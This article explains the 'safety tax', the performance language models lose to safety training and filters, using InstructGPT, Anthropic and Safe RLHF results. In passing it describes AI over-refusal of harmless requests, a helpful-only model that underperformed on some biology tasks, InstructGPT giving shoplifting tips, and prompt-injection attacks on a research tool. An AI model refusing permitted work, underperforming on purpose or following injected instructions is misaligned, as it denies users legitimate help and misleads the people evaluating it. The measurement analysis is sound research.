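# The performance cost of safety constraints in language models

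## What the safety tax is and where the idea came from

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer such models to the public usually train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, or add filters that block them. The safety tax is the drop in measured performance from an unrestricted model to its safe counterpart. In the simplest test, a developer prepares the same model with and without the safety constraints, gives both versions the same work, and looks for what the safe version can no longer do. Part of the difference is deliberate, such as the refusal to plan a poisoning. The rest is a problem, as when the safe version refuses to help with toxicology homework or gets a calculation wrong that the unrestricted version gets right.

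Researchers have used the word "unrestricted" for quite different models, and the size of the tax depends on which one they compare with the safe model. Some use a base model, which was trained only to predict text. Others use a helpful-only model, which was trained to be a useful assistant but not to refuse harmful requests. Where the constraint is a filter, the natural comparison is with the same trained model running without it.

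### How developers build a model, and where a constraint can enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The result is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to requests. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward often comes from a second model that has learned from thousands of human choices between answers which one people tend to prefer. Too much training on this reward can lead the model to produce strange text that still scores well, so developers commonly add a KL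 penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the model's outputs move from those of the starting model.

Developers can build a safety constraint into the data by removing documents before pretraining or by adding examples of polite refusals to the fine-tuning set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case in which Ngo and colleagues filtered out documents likely to contain certain trigger phrases. The resulting model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting text in general. Removing documents is awkward because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a vaccine designer and a weapon maker both need to know how a virus enters a cell.

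Developers can also build safety constraints into the reward by lowering the score of harmful replies. They can do this using either human judgements or a safety classifier, which is a model that scores how likely a request or reply is to be harmful.

The same kind of classifier can also run outside the finished model as a filter. It either blocks what it flags or triggers a fallback, which passes the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A filter does not change the model's weights, so it cannot damage the model's skills. How much it hinders users depends largely on its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags as harmful.

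### Losses that go by the same name

The most visible loss is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model can also answer everything it should but answer worse, because safety training impaired other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues in which efforts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups. A constraint can also add computation or delay without changing the answers, as when a classifier has to check every reply before the user sees it.

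A model that refuses harmless questions and one that answers them less accurately can easily get the same score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored test questions. On a test of a hundred harmless chemistry questions that counts refusals as errors, a safe model that refuses five it could have answered correctly loses five points. A model that answers all hundred but gets five more wrong loses the same number. The fixes have little in common. Over-refusal calls for a better line between harmful and harmless requests, whereas a drop in answer quality calls for restoring or protecting a skill.

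### Why a small tax matters

"Alignment tax" is an older and broader term than "safety tax". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, which involves much more than refusing requests. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". LessWrong's reference page *Alignment Tax* treats "safety tax" as a synonym and includes developer time and extra computation as well as lost performance. According to the page, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, but if the tax is at its maximum, aligning the system makes it useless and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

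Two years before that talk, Christiano (2017) explained in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* why it matters how much efficiency developers give up for safety. Anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, Christiano observed, so the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. If safe methods produce noticeably less efficient systems, a developer who adopts them alone falls behind, and the most efficient systems come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Governments could require everyone to accept the loss of efficiency, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within a country and harder between countries, since a state that handicapped its own industry would fear that a less prudent rival might overtake it. On this view, society will accept some loss for safety, but a larger loss makes the necessary agreement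 harder to reach. Christiano's strict standard of success was that the share of resources going to alignment should shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

One reader commented on the post that requirements this demanding may not be necessary for a good outcome, and that researchers could spend years on them without meeting them or proving them impossible. This is a fair objection to using zero tax as a research target. It weakens the argument about competition less, because that argument assumes only that some developers will drop a burdensome precaution if others do.

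Christiano was thinking of future systems that could cause a catastrophe. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, brought the argument down to the ordinary market for language models. Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that Ouyang and colleagues belonged to, divided the costs as follows:

- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback.
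- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

The performance tax includes both over-refusal and worse answers. Leike proposed expressing it as the extra computation a safe model needs at the time of use to match the old score. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one does twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax at 40% when a model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but by the same reckoning it should be 30%, since only three of the four are extra.) This unit is appealing because a customer can read it as a price. But the tax can't be expressed this way for a request that the model refuses every time, because more attempts do not help.

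Leike offered rough figures for the other taxes, based on OpenAI's experience. The whole effort behind InstructGPT, the company's first widely used instruction-following model, probably cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, its base model. The process took about nine months the first time, but by 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike called this only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. The argument doesn't apply to an AI system that does alignment research, because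 it has no customers to lose. For such a system, Leike could imagine accepting a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax.

### InstructGPT and the first measured losses

The best-known early measurements of the safety tax come from the InstructGPT work. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of different models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward with a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, but reinforcement learning lowered the scores on several public language tests.

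The team's remedy was to mix the original kind of training back in. While the model learned from the reward, it also kept practising text prediction on documents from GPT-3's pretraining data. The training objective then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left(\log\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(z)\right)$$

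Here *x* is a request, *y* is the model's reply and *r* is the reward. The fraction compares the reply's probability under the model in training with its probability under the fine-tuned model that training started from, so the term with *β* is the KL penalty. The last term rises when the model predicts a pretraining passage *z* well, and *γ* sets its weight. The value of *γ* was zero in plain reinforcement learning and 27.8 in the mixed version.

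The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, counting and arithmetic over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
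| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer, and higher is better. With examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. Without examples, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the mixture raised it only to 15.23. A model that was only fine-tuned on written answers scored 15.79 on the same test, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the whole drop.

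Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a stronger KL penalty, on a smaller model. Even at a hundred times the usual strength, it did not restore the scores, and the reward dropped sharply. A plausible reason is that the penalty compares outputs only on the requests that appear in training, so it does little to protect skills those requests rarely use, such as translation. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of skills. Mixing in pretraining text doubled the time that reinforcement learning took. In Leike's terms, the team had exchanged part of a performance tax for a development tax. The development tax was modest, since training the final model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

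These figures are weak evidence of how much safety reduces performance, though, because they record the performance lost in turning a text predictor into an assistant that does what users ask. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and the team left refusal of harmful requests to later work. InstructGPT gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. When a prompt told it to be as biased and offensive as possible, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

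### The first results with harmlessness training

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did include safety, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected one set of human choices about which reply was more helpful, and another in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. They trained a preference model on both sets and used its scores as the reward. After this training, small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests, a decline the team called severe. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt contained no examples, and about equally well when it did. Further training of this kind also improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code.

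Bai and colleagues said the small models might call for caution because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and may have suited those better. They also warned that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, which can make rigidly formatted tests misleading.

The same project also encountered over-refusal. Early versions of the model met nearly any sensitive remark with a stock reply, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed mild displeasure. The team believed that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough because refusing is easier to learn. A model can score well on hostile prompts just by recognising them and declining, whereas being helpful takes many different skills. Increasing the share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

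That cure raises the question of how much of the conflict is real and how much comes from poor training. The trade-off frontier is the set of models that no developer could make safer without losing capability, or more capable without losing safety. A model short of the frontier can still improve on one without losing the other. Bai and colleagues found some evidence that the conflict is weaker in larger models, at least in the preference models used to score responses. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

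Their conclusion that alignment came at "essentially no cost" is still broader than the comparison allows. The difference between a safe assistant and its base model is the sum of two changes:

safe − base = (helpful-only − base) + (safe − helpful-only)

If training a model to be an assistant adds six points on a test and training it to refuse takes away two, comparing it with the base model shows a gain of four and hides the loss. Bai and colleagues had trained a helpful-only model, which crowdworkers found far easier to provoke into harmful replies, but they used base models for the benchmark comparison. Ouyang and colleagues trained no model to refuse and measured only the change from base to helpful-only. The tests used in 2022 also asked mostly for short answers, so they provided little evidence about long chains of reasoning, where later researchers found losses.

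## How to measure the gap between a safe model and an unrestricted one

When both models take the same test, the safety tax is a simple subtraction:

$$\text{tax}=\text{unrestricted score}-\text{safe score}$$

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the model's score before safety training minus its score afterward. A positive number is a loss, and a negative number means that the safe model did better. A researcher has to choose which model supplies the first score and how to score a refusal. Either choice can change the result by more than the loss being measured.

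### What each baseline isolates

Comparing a safe model with a base model, as Bai and colleagues did in their benchmarks, mixes the effects of safety training and assistant training. The comparison is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether post-training as a whole helped.

A helpful-only model has already had the assistant training, so the gap between it and the safe model isolates the effect of safety training if the two models were otherwise trained alike. In practice they may not be. OpenAI (2025) describes "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions of its small reasoning model o3-mini in the model's system card, a safety report published with the model. OpenAI used the pre-mitigation version only for research and trained it to comply even when the answer would be unsafe. It also used a different post-training procedure from the one it used for the launched model, so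 any difference in score could come from other differences between the procedures.

A helpful-only model can also perform below its full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a helpful-only variant that tended to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Such behavior lowers the unrestricted score and makes the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect the conclusions about biological risk.

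Comparing the same model with and without safety classifiers rules out differences in training as a cause of any performance gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers for high-risk subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Any difference between them beyond chance comes from those classifiers. The comparison does not measure the cost of the safety training that both versions share.

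Sun and colleagues' formula uses a pre-trained model as the baseline, but their experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained. They therefore measured how much performance a finished assistant loses when safety training is added. This figure would be useful to a company that customises a public model, but it could differ a good deal from the performance lost when the assistant was first made safe.

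### How to score a refusal

To separate the points lost to refusals from those lost to worse answers, let *B* be the set of questions that the safe model or its filter blocks, *A* the set it answers, and *N* the total. If *u* and *s* are the two models' scores on each question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the gap splits into two sums:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in B}(u_i-s_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}(u_i-s_i)$$

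In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the unrestricted model gets 800 right. The safe model refuses 50 questions, 40 of which the unrestricted model got right. On the remaining 950, the safe model gets 741 right and the unrestricted model gets 760. The measured gap depends on how the researcher treats the 50 refusals.

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Unrestricted model | Safe model | Tax in points |
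|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 741 of 1,000 (74.1%) | 5.9 |
| Leave those questions out for both models | 760 of 950 (80.0%) | 741 of 950 (78.0%) | 2.0 |
| Use a fallback model, which gets 30 of them right | 800 of 1,000 (80.0%) | 771 of 1,000 (77.1%) | 2.9 |

When refusals count as wrong, blocked questions account for 4.0 points of the 5.9-point gap and worse answers account for 1.9. The fallback reduces the blocked part to 1.0 point and doesn't change the part from worse answers. Excluding the blocked questions gives a gap of 2.0 points rather than 1.9 only because the same 19 lost answers are divided by 950 questions instead of 1,000.

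The first treatment suits a user who needs an answer and has nowhere else to get it. The third suits a product that passes blocked requests to another model. Whether a product does this can depend on how a customer reaches it, so the same model can have a different tax in an app than in an API. Anthropic's apps automatically send requests that Fable 5's fallback classifiers flag to a Claude Opus model, while its API blocks them by default unless a developer chooses a fallback.

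Excluding refused questions can hide damage that safety training did to a skill, even though it is the natural way to test for that damage. A safe model mostly refuses questions close to dangerous subjects, and damage to its knowledge may be worst there too. Once those questions are excluded, nobody can tell whether the model could still have answered them.

All three treatments also assume that an answer would have been desirable. If some of the 50 questions asked for help with a poisoning, the model was meant to refuse them, and a researcher should count those refusals separately from refusals of harmless requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study of training models to give safe answers instead of simply refusing, separates benign, dual-use and malicious requests for a similar reason. A safe partial answer is also hard to score as right or wrong. The study's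 human reviewers saw anonymised replies side by side in random order, rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3, and ranked the replies by helpfulness.

### Two ways of counting refusals in a biosecurity test

The choice of scoring rule can matter far more than it does in the constructed example. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) built a program that screens genome-editing plans. They also tested whether language models could do part of the job by judging whether a protein is hazardous from its sequence. They gave three Claude models 844 sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless controls. A model could return a verdict or decline to engage with the sequence.

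Ali and colleagues scored the results twice, first excluding the sequences that the model declined to classify, then counting them as if the model had classified them as hazardous.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins declined | Toxin stand-ins caught: refusals excluded | Toxin stand-ins caught: refusals as alarms | False alarms: refusals excluded | False alarms: refusals as alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
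| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 482 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 399 of 482 | 2.4% | 83.2% | 0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 368 of 482 | 28.1% | 83.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% |

If refusals are excluded, Opus catches more than ten times as large a share of the toxin stand-ins as Sonnet. If refusals count as alarms, the two models catch the same share, and the main difference is that Sonnet raises many more false alarms. An ordinary capability test would count refusals as wrong. Opus judged 114 of the 482 toxin stand-ins and caught 32, so its catch rate under that rule is 6.6%. The same replies give a rate of about 28% if refusals are excluded and 83% if they count as alarms.

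Ali and colleagues treat a refusal as a policy response that correlates with hazard, not as a finding that a sequence is hazardous. That seems right, and it is a reason not to read the 83% as a measure of skill. The 28% isn't a clean measure either, because Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins but only 7% of the controls, so the sequences it did judge were a heavily skewed sample. The experiment didn't include a helpful-only model, so it can't show how much safety training changed any of these rates.

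A test should also record why an answer is missing. Ali and colleagues kept refusals, missing calls and technical failures apart from scored answers. In a smaller run on 200 of the sequences, they captured no response from a DeepSeek model for 65 sequences. If they had counted those as refusals, they would have mistaken a gap in data collection for caution by the model.

### Telling a loss from chance

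A test contains only some of the questions that a researcher could have asked, so part of any gap is luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 950 questions that both models answered in the constructed example, the standard error is about 1.3 points for each model. If each model had faced its own random set of 950 questions, the 2.0-point gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the true gap could easily be zero.

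A paired comparison does better because both models answer the same questions. An unusually hard question then lowers both scores and cancels out of the gap. The remaining uncertainty comes from the questions on which the models disagree. If only the unrestricted model is right on *b* questions and only the safe model is right on *c*, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

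Suppose *b* is 40 and *c* is 21, which gives the required difference of 19. The margin shrinks to 1.6 points, so the loss probably lies between 0.4 and 3.6 points and is unlikely to be chance. But if *b* is 100 and *c* is 81, the difference is still 19 and the margin is 2.8 points, which is too wide to rule out zero. A researcher therefore needs the results for each question, because the two total scores don't show how often the models disagreed. At the lower rate of disagreement, a test would need about 2,500 questions for the margin around a one-point loss to exclude zero.

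A model's performance also varies between attempts at the same question. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) calculates margins of error by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI notes that this captures variation between attempts but not all the variation between problems, so the margins can be too narrow, particularly on very small tests. They are reasonable for judging whether a model would repeat its score on the same problems, but less so for judging whether it would do as well on similar ones.

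Near-duplicate questions make a test look larger than it is. Ali and colleagues checked their screening program for over-refusal by giving it 288 legitimate research plans, and it refused none. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent plans is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* at 288, setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of 1.03% for *r*. But 280 of the plans came from one template and differed only in the name of a gene. The whole set used three templates, and counting each template as one plan raises the upper limit to 63.2%. That limit is deliberately pessimistic, but the 1.03% limit assumes the plans are independent, which they clearly are not.

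Researchers often don't report how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish them well. On a very easy test, a safe model can lose some ability and still pass. Very hard tests can also hide a loss, because a model that already scores near zero has little room to drop. For example, GPT-4.5 with its safety measures solved only 2% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, even with 12 attempts at each.

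### Equal training and equal conditions

Statistical margins do not correct for differences between the two models other than their safety constraints. For example, a developer might give the safe model extra reinforcement learning on both refusals and mathematics. If its mathematics score rises, the comparison will show a negative tax even if the refusal training reduced performance somewhat.

Matching the computation spent on training prevents this, and there are two reasonable ways to do it. A developer can give both models the same capability training and then add safety training to one of them. The gap then measures how safety training changed existing skills. Alternatively, the developer can give both models the same total training budget, so that each hour of safety training replaces an hour of other training. The gap then also includes what the model would have learned in that hour.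 This second comparison is closer to the choice that a developer with limited computing power faces.

As a control for the first method, researchers can give the unrestricted model the same amount of extra training on harmless examples. If its performance drops as much as the safe model's, the cause is probably the extra training itself rather than the safety content. Repeating both runs from different random starting points shows how much the result depends on chance in training, which testing one pair of finished models on more questions can't show.

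Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that interfere with existing skills, but they also list other possible causes, including the choice of data, a badly specified training objective, poorly calibrated refusals, the settings of the training algorithm and the sensitivity of the benchmark. All of these can contribute to a gap between two commercial models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports controlled experiments separately from production models, which is sensible because a production model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways.

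Both models also need the same prompts, tools and limit on computation for reasoning, because a model that can reason for longer may make up for lost performance by using more computation. Researchers need to keep the model versions fixed too. Ali and colleagues recorded a DeepSeek model as catching no toxin stand-ins in an early measurement and 78% of those it judged in a later one, which they took as a sign of instability across model versions.

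### Losses that an average hides

In the constructed example, the safe model's overall score fell from 80.0% to 74.1%. If all 50 refusals came from the test's 60 virology questions, the model could score at most 10 out of 60 in that field, which would make it almost useless to a virologist. Someone who used it for tax law would notice no refusals. If virology made up a smaller part of the test, the overall score would fall by less, but the model would be no more useful to a virologist.

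In an average score, gains in one skill can also offset losses in another. Sun and colleagues summarise general capability as the average of six tests, including factual questions, graduate-level science and following instructions. They also report each test's results separately, so readers can check whether the average hides a drop.

Splitting a test by field leaves fewer questions in each field, which makes each score less precise. With 60 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 5 points, so only a large loss stands out. A researcher who checks 20 fields at the usual 95% level should also expect about one of them to show a difference by chance. It helps to name the fields most at risk, such as virology and toxicology for a biology filter, before looking at the results. A second test with fresh questions could then confirm any loss.

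### Restating a loss as delay

A loss in points is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't know the test. Christiano's concern was that careful developers would fall behind, and time is a more natural unit for that. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, stands at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models' scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. One point is therefore worth about 26 days:

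$$\text{delay in days}=\text{loss in index points}\times\frac{365}{14}$$

If safety constraints lower a leading model's score by three index points, they put it about 11 weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. This delay is separate from Leike's time-to-deployment tax, the months a developer spends making the model safe, and a developer could face both.

The formula applies only to points on Epoch AI's index. The 2.0 percentage points in the constructed example do not amount to 52 days, because a percentage point on one test has no fixed value on the index. To convert the difference to days, a researcher would have to run both versions of a model on the benchmarks behind the index and calculate an index score for each.

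Even then, small delays would be hard to establish. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is roughly 11 weeks of progress either way. Two versions of one model tested on the same benchmarks would share some of this error, so the gap between them should be more certain than either score, but a one-point loss would probably still be hard to distinguish from zero.

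The number of days that one point represents also changes with the rate of progress. Before the current reasoning models, the best scores rose by only 6 points a year, so one point equaled about 61 days. Faster progress shortens the delay without reducing the loss of capability. The calculation also assumes that later models will make up for the loss. They will if a model is slightly worse at everything, but a virologist whose questions the model always refuses may still get no answer after several new versions.

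### Published comparisons of helpful-only and final models

The most direct evidence on the effect of safety training would come from comparing a helpful-only model with its final safe counterpart, otherwise trained the same way, on the same ordinary tests. Anthropic had both versions of Mythos 5 but did not make this comparison. It used an earlier helpful-only version for automated tests on known biological weapons, trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack, and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. It used the final model for automated tests related to novel weapons and for an exercise in which biologists designed a defence against a crop disease, since refusals were not a problem there.

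In a footnote to section 2.2.1 of the card, Anthropic states that it "did not directly compare performance" between the two versions, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation may well be correct, but it is a judgement, and it does not cover skills such as mathematics or translation. Readers cannot calculate the performance gap from the published scores either, because the two versions were given different tests. Anthropic also mentions that outside evaluators may receive a model with harmlessness training, without it, or in both forms, and an evaluator with both could compare them.

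A developer assessing danger has little need to measure this gap. It wants to know the most a model could do for someone who got past the refusals, and a helpful-only version is good enough for that. Anthropic again used a helpful-only version in the influence-campaign test for the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI likewise describes its pre-mitigation tests as an attempt to examine the "worst known case".

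OpenAI's safety advisers gave o3-mini the same risk levels before and after mitigation to err on the side of caution, so the equal ratings are not evidence of equal ability. The *deep research system card*, which covers OpenAI's tool for researching questions on the web, reports how often prompt injection attacks succeeded before and after mitigation. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads. The results show how well the mitigation worked against the attacks, but measuring any loss in performance would require testing both versions on ordinary research tasks.

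## How a safety classifier becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a single number, so a developer who wants a model to be both helpful and safe must combine two scores into one. The formula largely determines whether a risky request gets a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, so it also affects how much of the safety tax comes from refusals.

### One training step

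Training often starts from a helpful-only model. The developer gives it a batch of prompts, some ordinary and some that invite harmful replies, and the model responds to each. A reward model then rates each reply's helpfulness, *h*, and a safety classifier rates its safety, *s*. Suppose both ratings run from 0 to 1 and the model has written three replies to a user who asked how thieves get into locked cars. The scores for these replies are invented.

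| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer with working instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Partial answer: common methods in outline, and how to guard against them | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A formula combines each pair of ratings into one reward, *r*, from which the KL penalty is subtracted. The training algorithm, commonly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the result with a predicted score for that prompt. It makes replies that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each change. If the reward is *h* times *s*, the full answer scores 0.30, the partial answer 0.57 and the refusal 0.10, for an average of 0.32. Ignoring the KL penalty, the update makes partial answers more likely, refusals less likely and full answers slightly less likely. The model then writes new replies, and the cycle repeats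 hundreds or thousands of times.

The strength of the KL penalty, *β*, can matter as much as the formula. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the full answer 90% of the time, the partial answer 8% and the refusal 2%. With the product as the reward and *β* at 0.1, the trained model gives the partial answer 57% of the time and the full answer 43%. Halving *β* to 0.05 raises the share of partial answers to 95%. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its old behavior, which on dangerous prompts is what the developer wants to change.

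### A fixed penalty for harm

The simplest formula subtracts a price for harm from the helpfulness score:

$$r=h-L(1-s)$$

The developer chooses the weight *L* before training. In the example, the best reply depends entirely on that choice.

| Reply | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | **0.65** | −0.40 | −13.0 |
| Partial answer | 0.575 | **0.50** | −0.40 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

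The partial answer gets the highest reward for any weight between about 0.62 and 10. That range applies only to this prompt, but the design uses one weight to trade helpfulness against harm on every subject, from rude jokes to nerve agents. A high *L* also magnifies small safety deductions. At a weight of 20, the partial answer loses one point for scoring 0.05 below perfect safety. One point is also the maximum score for helpfulness, so the model learns to refuse.

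Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 in *Safe RLHF*, which calls the method by its older name, "reward shaping". Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but produced smaller improvements than the team's own method, which adjusts the weight during training. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. The weights do not correspond to values of *L* in the example, because the paper's scores were not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

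Meta still used fixed weights in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts, and the helpfulness model scored replies to ordinary ones. The weights therefore set how hard training pushed on each set of prompts, rather than how much harm counted against helpfulness within one reply. Applied to the same reply, they would be equivalent to an *L* of about 0.43, and the full answer would score higher.

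The same experiment shows that a weight's effect can change when a developer adds another reward. Han and colleagues added a third reward, which predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji, without changing the other two weights. With the new reward weighted at 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users rarely send a heart to a model that has just refused them, so the new reward tended to penalize valid refusals.

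### A limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, wanted to avoid choosing the weight by hand. Their method, Safe RLHF, asks for the most helpful model whose average harm stays under a limit. In the terms of the example, with *d* as the limit:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[h]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[1-s]\le d$$

Training still uses a penalty, but the weight, now written *λ*, changes as it proceeds:

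$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k\left(\text{average harm}-d\right)$$

*λ* rises when the average harm is above the limit, which increases the penalty for unsafe replies, and falls when the average harm is below it, which lets training favor helpfulness again. The constant *α* sets how fast *λ* changes.

Take a limit of 0.1. The full answer has a harm of 0.7 and the partial answer 0.05. While the model gives full answers, *λ* climbs. Once it passes about 0.62, partial answers earn more, harm drops below the limit, and *λ* starts to fall again. The best mixture uses up the whole allowance:

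$$0.7p+0.05(1-p)=0.1,\qquad p\approx0.077$$

The most helpful model that satisfies the constraint gives the full answer about 7.7% of the time, so someone who asks for the instructions a dozen times will probably get them.

This happens because the limit applies to the average. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be harmless, then relaxed the requirement because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the relaxed version the "expected safety constraint" and defines the safety of a single reply separately. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If only a tenth of the training prompts are dangerous and the rest produce no harm, giving the full answer to every dangerous prompt yields an average harm of 0.07, which is within the limit. *λ* then falls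 towards zero, and training no longer discourages the full answers.

A developer can leave a margin by setting the limit on the safe side of the boundary between safe and harmful replies. Dai and colleagues' scoring put that boundary at zero, with harmful replies above it. They set the limit at zero in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two, so the average reply had to score well below the boundary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method still has no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a version with a statistical guarantee.

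Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another more often on the separate rankings (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than on a single overall preference (62%). The team trained the harm-scoring model on both the rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. When they used the output of an ordinary safety classifier instead, the language model improved much less in harmlessness. A likely reason is that a classifier trained only to separate safe from unsafe replies gives little guidance on which of two unsafe replies is worse, and training needs that information to improve a model step by step.

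Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small public model that followed instructions but readily produced harmful text. After three rounds of training, the share of its replies that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Its Elo ratings, calculated from human judges' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means winning about 89% of comparisons.

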